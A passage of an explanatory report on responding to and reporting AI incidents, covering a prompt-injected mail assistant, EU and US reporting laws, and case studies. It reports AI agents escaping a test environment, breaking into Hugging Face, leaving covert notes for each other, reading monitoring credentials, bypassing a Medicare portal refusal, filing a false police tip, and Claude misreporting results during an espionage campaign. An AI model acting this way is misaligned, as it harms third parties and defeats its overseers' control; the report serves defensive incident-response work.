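| Delete the three known files and test | 3.5 hours | 3 | Other hostile files may use a different address |
| Restore the clean backup only | 5 hours | About 5,000 | The attacker may have planted something before the 9th |
| Restore it and add employees' documents | 6 hours | About 600 | An employee may have pasted in hostile text |

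The team chooses the last option, and search returns at 15:00, within the eight-hour objective. Five people then review the 600 outside documents. At three minutes per document, this takes them six hours, so the index is complete 12 hours after the team turned off search. Without provenance records, they would have had to review all 5,000 documents, which would have taken more than six working days.

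The company's 24-hour recovery point objective was therefore misleading. A nightly backup limits the loss to 24 hours only if someone notices the poisoning before the next backup. Otherwise, the loss can be as long as the time the poisoning goes unnoticed plus one day, or 13 days in this case. Faster detection, longer retention and records that let the team restore trustworthy documents quickly would help, but more frequent backups would barely make a difference.

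The assistant's ability to send messages takes longer to restore because no clean version of the model exists, so the team changes the design. For existing suppliers, ordinary software now takes the address from the purchasing system, regardless of which address the reader finds in an email. The team replays the original attack 200 times. The reader still returns the attacker's address in 57 runs, but all 200 draft messages are addressed to the real supplier. The team also checks that it can still remove the assistant's permission to send, and that the logs record each attempt.

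The heads of purchasing and security sign a note accepting the remaining risks. The reader may still report a false date or amount, and employees must telephone new suppliers to confirm their addresses. At 15:00 on the 22nd, the company turns sending back on for five employees, just over 51 hours after the duty responder turned it off. Purchasing staff have been sending their own mail in the meantime, slowly but without serious trouble. The company therefore keeps its eight-hour recovery objective for search and sets a separate three-day objective for sending.

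## Who has to be told about an AI incident, and how soon?

While the company with the hijacked mail assistant was restoring it, other people may have needed to hear about the attack: a data protection authority, the supplier whose contract had leaked, and the provider of the model. Information about an incident travels in four different ways, with different purposes:

- Mandatory reports go to an authority by a legal deadline, so that it can supervise or help.
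- Notices to affected parties go to the people and companies an incident may have harmed, so that they can protect themselves.
- Voluntary sharing goes to other firms and to governments, often continuously, so that they can prepare.
- Vulnerability disclosure goes first to whoever can repair a flaw and later to the public. There may have been no incident at all.

Legal duties to report incidents can discourage companies from sharing information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, raised this problem at NIST's May 2026 workshop, in slides available as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It warned governments against creating information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. If an engineer triggered a legal reporting deadline by telling a competitor about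 a new attack, the company's lawyers would advise saying nothing.

### The duties and their dates

Most deadlines already in force come from cybersecurity and data protection law and apply whether or not the incident involves AI. In the table, a CSIRT is a national computer security incident response team, and ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Law | Trigger | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Applies from |
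|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | Provider to the national market surveillance authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Model provider to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
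| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, or a severe incident affects its security | Manufacturer to a CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | 11 September 2026 |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Significant incident at an organisation in a covered sector | The organisation to a CSIRT or other national authority | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report a month later | 18 October 2024, through national laws, some of them late |
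| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The organisation responsible for the data to a data protection authority | 72 hours | 25 May 2018 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
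| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | Developer to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Substantial cyber incident, or payment of a ransom | Covered organisation to CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | Not yet in force |

The time limit for reporting usually starts when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, so an organisation that detects an attack after three months can still report on time.

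### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Article 73 of the AI Act is the EU's main rule on reporting harm from AI systems. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess credit or act as a safety component in a medical device. An incident is serious if the system, whether or not anyone attacked it, directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

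The provider must report an incident once it has established that the system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. It can send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, but it has to tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. Responders should therefore copy an assistant's memory and check with their lawyers before resetting it.

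In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, on high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These sections will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a later chapter, and the amendment did not change its start date. According to the law firm alert *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that the EU did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026.

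Article 73 therefore formally applies but covers very little, because the EU postponed Section 1, which contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. It also postponed the deployer's duty, in Section 3, to tell the provider about a serious incident. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start will come under them only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. For example, a hiring tool launched in 2026 and never redesigned might never fall under Article 73, so the amendment probably does more than delay incident reports by sixteen months.

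The amendment also changed who receives some reports. When one company built both the model and the system, or when the AI is part of a very large online platform, the provider generally reports to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Office then passes the information to the national authority. In November 2025 the Commission said it was still preparing guidance on serious incidents.

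### Reports about the most capable models

The postponement does not affect general-purpose models. Their providers have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Only providers of models that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones, must report incidents. This duty also covers developers based outside the EU, because the Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

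"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets specific deadlines. A company that has signed the code makes a first report within two days if its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day limit covers both the theft of model weights and cases where a model copies its own weights to an outside system.

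The Commission does not seem to have learned all it wanted from such reports. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. The newsletter also describes an open letter from civil society groups and researchers, who object that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations and want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Reporting deadlines are hard to enforce when only the company knows that an incident happened.

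California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computation used in training. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are the theft of model weights and the loss of control over a model, which count only if they result in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, which is new in law, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test meant to provoke it doesn't count. This fourth kind is close to the US agencies' "control incident", but it probably doesn't include an agent that breaks into another company during a test without deceiving its developer.

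New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026 so that it largely follows the Californian law. The main difference for incident response is that developers will have 72 hours to report, instead of California's 15 days. A developer covered by both laws would sensibly work to New York's deadline.

### CIRCIA, four years on

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but it has no effect until CISA issues a final rule. CISA sent that rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review in November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026), so its final scope is unknown. CISA's 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in sixteen sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).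 According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), these organisations would have to keep records of a reported incident for two years, and CISA could issue subpoenas.

National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. The reporting trigger it quotes is narrower than the definition of an incident in SP 800-61. The incident must "actually" jeopardise information or a system, so an imminent threat is not enough, and it must do so "without lawful authority". That last condition is hard to apply to AI. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the existing federal definitions do not fit an agent that causes harm while using access it was given, according to the filings summarised in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). If CISA keeps the proposed wording, it might be open to dispute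 whether a power company has to report a substation shutdown caused by its own agent.

Other US duties apply in the meantime. Defence contractors with security clearance have 72 hours to report a cyber incident to the Department of War, and listed companies have four days to tell investors about one they have judged material, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* explains. A Senate bill would also require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

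### One breach, several clocks

Suppose a hospital in the EU uses an email assistant that runs as an app on staff computers. The software company that sells the app rents the model from a US developer. At 09:00 on a Monday in December 2026, the hospital discovers that a hostile email has made the assistant send 2,000 patients' records to a stranger. The hospital takes its booking system offline for the day to check for further damage, and at noon it tells the software company about the incident.

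| Due | Who acts | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:00 | Hospital | Early warning under NIS2 |
| Tuesday 12:00 | Software company | Early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Thursday 09:00 | Hospital | Fuller report under NIS2, and a separate one under the GDPR |
| Thursday 12:00 | Software company | Fuller report under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Without undue delay | Hospital | Notice to the patients, because leaked health records put them at high risk |
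| 14 days after a remedy is available | Software company | Final report under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| A month after the fuller report | Hospital | Final report under NIS2 |

This assumes that the national authority would consider the incident significant under NIS2, which seems likely for a hospital that has lost its booking system for a day. The software company also has to inform the app's users. Nobody can offer a complete fix for prompt injection, but a "remedy" can be a workaround, and removing the assistant's permission to send mail would presumably qualify.

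The US developer, whose model followed the hostile instruction, may not have to file an AI-specific report. An email assistant is not a high-risk system, and nobody has been injured, so SB 53 does not apply. If the model poses systemic risk, someone could argue that it indirectly led to a breach of patients' fundamental rights, which would start the reporting deadline under Article 55. But the developer may not know about the leak unless the software company tells it.

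Some of the reporting deadlines would not apply if the facts were slightly different. If a nurse had refused to approve the message, the hospital would have had a near-miss, which it could report voluntarily. If staff had used the assistant through a website instead of an app, the Cyber Resilience Act would probably not have applied, because it covers products, not standalone services. If the assistant had sent the records to the wrong address with no attacker involved, the hospital's duties would have been the same, since both NIS2 and the GDPR cover accidents. European law is better suited than US law to an agent that fails without being attacked, because of cybersecurity and privacy rules that lawmakers wrote without agents in mind.

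If someone steals the US developer's weights instead, the developer has five days to tell the AI Office, provided it has signed the EU's code and sells the model in the EU. It has to tell California only if the theft leads to death or injury, and New York's law and CIRCIA are not yet in force. A company that isn't publicly traded could therefore have its weights stolen without having to tell any US authority under the laws in the table.

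### Reporting under the Key Practices

The October 2026 Key Practices fill part of this gap with voluntary advice. Reporting is the last of the document's five stages, but the agencies want it to continue throughout an incident. National Law Review describes the three practices.

The first is to coordinate with affected parties. An operator whose agent escaped its test environment should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through. It should give their responders timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with the companies that supplied the model, the tests and the infrastructure. Transcripts are a valuable addition to an ordinary breach notice because they can show what the agent was trying to do. A victim's own logs might show a login at 02:14 and a copied file, while the transcript could show that the agent was looking for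 a password and where it put that password.

The second practice is to notify the government. The operator first meets its legal duties, then voluntarily reports control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI, as NIST's AI centre is now called, and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The agencies ask what the agent did without authorization and why, because a list of compromised machines would leave out what is new about such a case. The third practice is to inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA.

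The advice on notifying victims is the most useful of the three, because a stranger has no contract with the laboratory and may have no other way of finding out. One practical weakness, which the Mitiga co-founder points out in TechRadar, is that the document tells a laboratory to revoke only the credentials under its own control, so victims have to revoke their own. To do that, they need a notice that lists the accounts, keys and tokens the agent touched, rather than one that says only that it "accessed some systems".

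### Sharing without an obligation

The Frontier Model Forum runs a channel for its member companies to share information about vulnerabilities (such as a way to get round a model's restrictions), threats (such as an attempt to steal or manipulate a model) and "capabilities of concern" (such as skill at cyberattacks). The channel is separate from mandatory reporting, which probably makes members more willing to speak, because they are not talking to a regulator.

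The channel is limited to Forum members. Hospitals that deploy an assistant do not belong, and neither do most of the firms that build products on members' models. The channel's categories also leave a gap, because an agent that strays from its task without an attacker's involvement is not clearly a vulnerability or a threat, although a member could report the skill the agent showed in doing it.

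CISA's channels are open to far more organisations but have less to do with AI. On 9 November 2026 it introduced a more detailed voluntary reporting form, which covers malware, hacking, insider threats and deception of staff. The form uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks. MeriTalk explains that common terms help CISA connect incidents that look unrelated. ATT&CK's terms would work well for reporting that an intruder stole model weights through a badly configured server, but a company reporting a prompt injection would need something like ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

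CISA has also set up an alliance named ANCHOR-CI to improve information sharing with critical infrastructure, and the Trump administration announced in February that it was working on an AI security collaboration framework, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026). In its reply to NIST, the Agentic Futures Initiative proposed using the existing information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which companies in one industry, such as banking, warn one another. This is an attractive idea for deployers, because a bank's fraud team is more likely to read a warning from other banks than one from a group of AI developers. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST also plans to look at AI-specific sharing and may update SP 800-150, its guide to sharing threat information.

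### Why AI flaws fit poorly into CVE

Researchers who find a flaw in conventional software usually tell its maker privately, allow time for a patch (often 90 days), and then publish. Under the CVE system, an authorised organisation, often the maker itself, gives the flaw a number that everyone can use and publishes a record of the product, the affected versions and usually the remedy. A company's scanning tools compare these records with its list of installed software to identify what needs patching.

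Each step assumes that a flaw belongs to a specific version of a specific product, but a provider can change a rented model, its standing instructions or its filters without changing the name that customers see. An attack that a researcher reports on Monday may not work on Wednesday, and nobody outside the provider can tell whether the provider fixed the model or the attack failed by chance. A maker who tried the mail assistant's hidden instruction only three times might, in good faith, close the report as impossible to reproduce.

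It is also hard to decide what counts as one flaw. Under CVE's rules, flaws generally get separate numbers if a maker can fix them separately. Prompt injection could then be counted as one flaw shared by every language model, but that record would be useless for deciding what to patch. Counting every wording that works as a new flaw would produce millions of records. The same wording may also fool several companies' models, so if a researcher tells only one company and then publishes, the other companies' customers are exposed.

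CVE works for the software around a model. EchoLeak received a CVE number because it was a flaw in one product that Microsoft could fix. The record described what had happened but required no action from customers. CVE may also work for a poisoned model that people download, because the model's hash identifies the exact file and a scanner could search for it.

Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked NIST for a database of AI vulnerabilities similar to CVE, the Technology Policy Institute found. To be useful, an entry would need to record the test date, the model's settings and tools, the number of attempts and successes, and which other models the researcher tried. Publishing a flaw in conventional software is fairly safe once a patch exists, but when there is no patch to wait for, publishing the exact text of an attack on an AI model helps attackers for as long as the attack works.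 An entry might therefore describe the method publicly and give the text only to affected providers.

### What to put in the contract

The laws above mostly place the duty to report on one organisation while another has the evidence. The hospital must explain to two authorities what happened, but the software company has the assistant's logs, and the US developer may have the only record of what the model read. The GDPR helps a little by requiring a supplier that handles personal data to tell its customer about a breach without undue delay, but the customer depends on its contract for any other information.

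Delays add up along the supply chain. If a developer has 72 hours to tell a reseller, and the reseller has 72 hours to tell the hospital, six days can pass before the hospital hears anything. The hospital's own reporting period may not have started by then, so it can still meet its legal deadline, but its patients have lost six days in which they could have protected themselves. Logs may also be deleted during a long delay. The Mitiga co-founder notes that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach, while companies typically keep logs for 90 days.

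National Law Review recommends reviewing the terms on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity (who pays for the damage) in the light of the Key Practices. A deployer could ask for the following:

- The provider gives notice within 24 hours of suspecting an incident, without waiting to confirm the cause, to an address that somebody reads at weekends.
- The notice lists the affected accounts, credentials, documents and times, and the provider updates it as it learns more.
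- The provider preserves prompts, outputs, tool calls and model versions as soon as the customer asks, and hands over those that concern the customer.
- The customer may pass this material to authorities, insurers and other victims despite the confidentiality clause.
- Resellers must obtain the same terms from their own suppliers.

Providers have reasonable objections to some of this. Giving notice on suspicion causes many false alarms, and one customer's logs may contain another's secrets. Lawyers will also worry that sharing the findings of an internal investigation may forfeit legal privilege, which can keep those findings out of court. The Key Practices do not address privilege. One way to protect it is to share the raw logs and timeline early and keep the lawyers' analysis separate.

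A ten-person firm has to accept a large AI company's standard terms, but it can read them before choosing a provider and keep its own logs of what the assistant did in its systems. An organisation that an AI agent attacks from outside has no such contract. The most it can do beforehand is publish a security contact so that a laboratory can notify the right person.

### Should AI incidents have their own channel?

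The argument for a single channel for AI incidents is that reporters would have one form to fill in and someone would see all the incidents together. At present, people report a stolen model, a biased hiring tool and an agent that escapes from a test to different authorities, if they report them at all. An article in Eurasia Review argues for a common international record of control failures and near-misses that would state the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. With such a record, a British evaluator could learn from a failure in a US laboratory. Senator Edward Markey's bill of September 2026 would go beyond collecting reports by creating a five-member board, without regulatory powers, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI.

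Existing cyber channels have staff, secure systems and years of practice, and the people who report incidents already know them. Using these channels also means that no one has to decide too early whether AI was the cause. A company that finds its customers' records online may need days to trace the leak to an AI assistant. If it had to choose between an AI form and a cyber form at the start, it would often choose wrongly or wait. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends building on the institutions that already respond to incidents. It adds that requiring reports does not replace the ability to respond, and that deadlines should leave time for proper analysis.

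The case for reporting attacks on AI systems through cyber channels is convincing, provided that CISA and its counterparts add a few questions about models, prompts and agents to their forms. The case is weak when harm occurs without an attacker. A cyber agency has little use for a report that a hiring tool rejected older applicants, and US legal definitions may not cover an agent that misused its own permissions. Those reports should go to bodies that understand them, such as the AI Office or CAISSI.

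Organizations could still report an incident in one place if the authorities routed the reports among themselves. The Digital Omnibus on AI does this on a small scale by requiring the AI Office to forward serious-incident reports to national authorities. CIRCIA has a similar provision, which would excuse a company from reporting to CISA if it had already reported to another federal agency that has agreed to share the information. In November 2025, the Commission separately proposed a single EU entry point for several kinds of cybersecurity and data breach reports. The hospital would then send one report on Thursday morning instead of two, and its security staff could return to working on the assistant.

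## How did incident response work in actual AI incidents?

Companies rarely publish enough about an incident for outsiders to see how long each step of the response took, but much of that information is public for three AI incidents in 2025 and 2026. Most of the dates come from companies describing their own conduct, so they are more reliable where a victim or an outside investigator confirms them.

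### Tokens stolen from the Drift chatbot

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and pass on sales leads. Its owner, the US company Salesloft, connected it to customers' other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records. Drift held an access token for each connection, and anyone who copied a token could read whatever the chatbot could read through that connection.

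The attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code storage service, at some time between March and June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* (2025). The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems, and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud servers. Between 8 and 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched that data for more credentials, according to TechTarget's *News brief Salesloft Drift breach update and timeline*. BeyondMachines' *Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations through Salesloft Drift* (2025) reports more than 700 victims.

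Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the Drift chatbot's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, two days after the theft had ended. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) published Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, on 26 August. Two days later they added that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection, and advised customers to treat every token that Drift held as compromised. The main containment step had therefore covered only one of Drift's connections for eight days.

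Salesloft brought in Google's security firm Mandiant on 28 August, according to Hackread's *Salesloft Drift Breach Traced to GitHub Compromise and Stolen OAuth Tokens* (2025). Salesloft then took the chatbot offline and traced the breach to the GitHub account on 7 September.

Drift's language model played no part in the breach. The attacker needed no prompt injection, and a company without an AI product could have lost its tokens in the same way. The breach was so large because the chatbot could reach many other systems, and that kind of access is also what makes many AI assistants useful. A customer who only removed the chatbot from its website would have left the tokens valid. Cancelling the tokens was not enough either if an employee had pasted a password into a sales record, because the attacker now had that password too.

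### The espionage campaign that misused Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its model Claude to break into organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

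The group told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. These tactics worked long enough for the group to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually led to its detection.

Anthropic was well placed to notice the attacks because, like a cloud provider, it could see the same group working on about 30 targets at once. But the targets were not necessarily Anthropic's customers, so it may have had no contract with them, no security contact there and no access to their systems.

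Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it found them, informed affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. Banning accounts one by one may have warned the group, but Claude was sometimes making several requests per second, so waiting to map the whole campaign could have let the group steal data from more victims.

The bans stopped the group from using Claude, but they didn't remove the group from its victims' networks. In one example from Anthropic, Claude had created a hidden account for later use, and there was evidence that the group had passed its access on to other teams. Only the victims could close those routes, so notifying them was an essential part of containment. Anthropic gives no dates for the notices or for the group's first use of Claude, so outsiders can't tell how long the victims were exposed.

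Claude's records of the campaign were also unreliable. Claude sometimes reported stealing credentials that did not work, or presented public information as secret information it had discovered. These errors hampered the attackers, but they would also mislead an investigator who relied on Claude's claims to list the victims.

Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November, about two months after detecting it. By then it had improved its classifiers for spotting cyberattacks and was prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Nearly everything publicly known about the response comes from Anthropic, which makes this case the hardest of the three to verify.

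### Warning signs at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models left the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. One of the two models, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage.

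OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier. In May, some agents in training could not get files they needed and began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplies software packages. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the first note to 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI reports no incident response at that point.

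On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and also saw the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Their decision looks bad now, but it was understandable, since network scanning is expected during a hacking test.

A week later the agents' heavy use of the package service made it crash. On 5 July responders found that the agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline, preserved its storage as evidence, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker. These steps are close to what SP 800-61 recommends for a compromised server. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again within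 minutes of midnight (UTC).

The responders had repaired the server, but the incident response leaders still did not know what the message board meant. The research prototype had also trained during the weeks when agents could leave such notes, and on 8 July its agents found a new way to leave them. Rebuilding the service had removed the agents' accounts and files but had not changed what the model had learned.

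### Hugging Face detects an unknown attacker

According to OpenAI, the agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. They ran commands on 41 machines, took credentials and downloaded four private collections of code.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several of those alerts together pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists improvements, including that serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that an alert had gone unanswered over the weekend, though the company does not say so.

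By 16 July Hugging Face had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked stolen credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It publicly disclosed the attack that day, without knowing who the attacker was or whether customers' data was affected, and advised all its users to replace their access tokens. It guessed that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its restrictions removed or a freely downloadable one.

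Hugging Face then corrected its account as it learned more. On 27 July it published a timeline of about 17,600 actions, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises. It later revised how long it said the attack had lasted and how it described the datasets, and on 30 July it corrected what it had written about a third party's role, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests. The incomplete warning on 16 July was better for users than a complete one two weeks later would have been, because they could change their tokens at once.

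Hugging Face wanted language models to help it analyse more than 17,000 logged events from the attack, but the commercial models it tried first refused. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards did not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It reports that the work took hours instead of days. A smaller company might not have had the staff and hardware to change models during an incident.

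### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI's staff saw the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference. At that point, nobody at OpenAI suspected its models.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. The activity came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI never directly detected the attack on Hugging Face, but discovered it by working backwards from this later one.

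Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. When an intruder works this fast, a company cannot count on having several hours to investigate.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. During its own response, Hugging Face had already revoked two of them and found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. That day, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's own models were likely responsible, and it disclosed this publicly on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed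 there had been no malicious intent.

Going from an alert to a notice in one day, and to public disclosure in two, is faster than most legal deadlines for reporting incidents require. OpenAI failed earlier, when its staff saw the signs in May, June and early July but didn't recognise where they could lead.

Containment took longer. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the prototype and models derived from it. On 29 July it found another saved version of a model from the same family still in use and shut it down. Ideally, an inventory made before the incident would have listed every copy of the models.

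OpenAI was slower than Hugging Face to publish details. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared the two companies' updates in late July. OpenAI's August report is much better. It includes a dated list of events, and in it OpenAI admits that earlier signals could have triggered a response sooner. The security company CrowdStrike checked the report's key findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed how the models had behaved. According to Breached.Company (2026), METR and Redwood Research worked on site without payment, and their findings agree with the accounts of OpenAI, Hugging Face and JFrog on the technical facts.

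### What OpenAI changed in its response process

OpenAI concluded that an agent's behaviour may not fit the usual categories of security incident or safety incident, so responders need help from several teams. The company is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident plan. The procedure will define which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also specify which teams must take part and who can stop a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

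OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning, known as chain of thought, to more training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

The pause rule is probably the most important change. On 27 June the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test, so it continued. Under the new rule, they would need evidence that the alert was false before letting the test continue. The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless research, and it will be hard to keep if false alarms become common. OpenAI is also working on a system to stop tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

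According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, and the next incident may be different. As of August, OpenAI had not yet made several of the other changes it planned.

### What other companies then found

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by 24 July it had found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

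The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic had had the evidence for about three months without anyone recognising it. It reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion. One had lost credentials after its security scanner installed a malicious software package that Claude had published. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

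Anthropic published a fuller account than it had to, but US congressman Casar (2026) complained in September that the company had not released the logs he had asked for or answered his question about how often its models had exceeded their limits in the past year.

OpenAI's wider review found another case. On 18 June, one of its agents was researching public spending on medicine when it was refused access by a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way around the refusal and got into non-public files. The files held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

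OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government that its agent had breached a Medicare portal. The company learned of the access on 11 August, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister on 1 September but did not mention it. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent a notice on 10 September to a general mailbox for reports of security flaws, and that the message did not reach Australia's national cyber centre until 15 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public later that month. He criticised OpenAI's delay and ordered an investigation into why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026).

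An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing without breaking into any system. On 18 July, while practising tasks on randomly chosen websites, the model filled in a public form and claimed to have seen someone near the scene. Anthropic had told it not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police website's spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it. The police say Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told them on 7 October, a delay they called "unacceptable" in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

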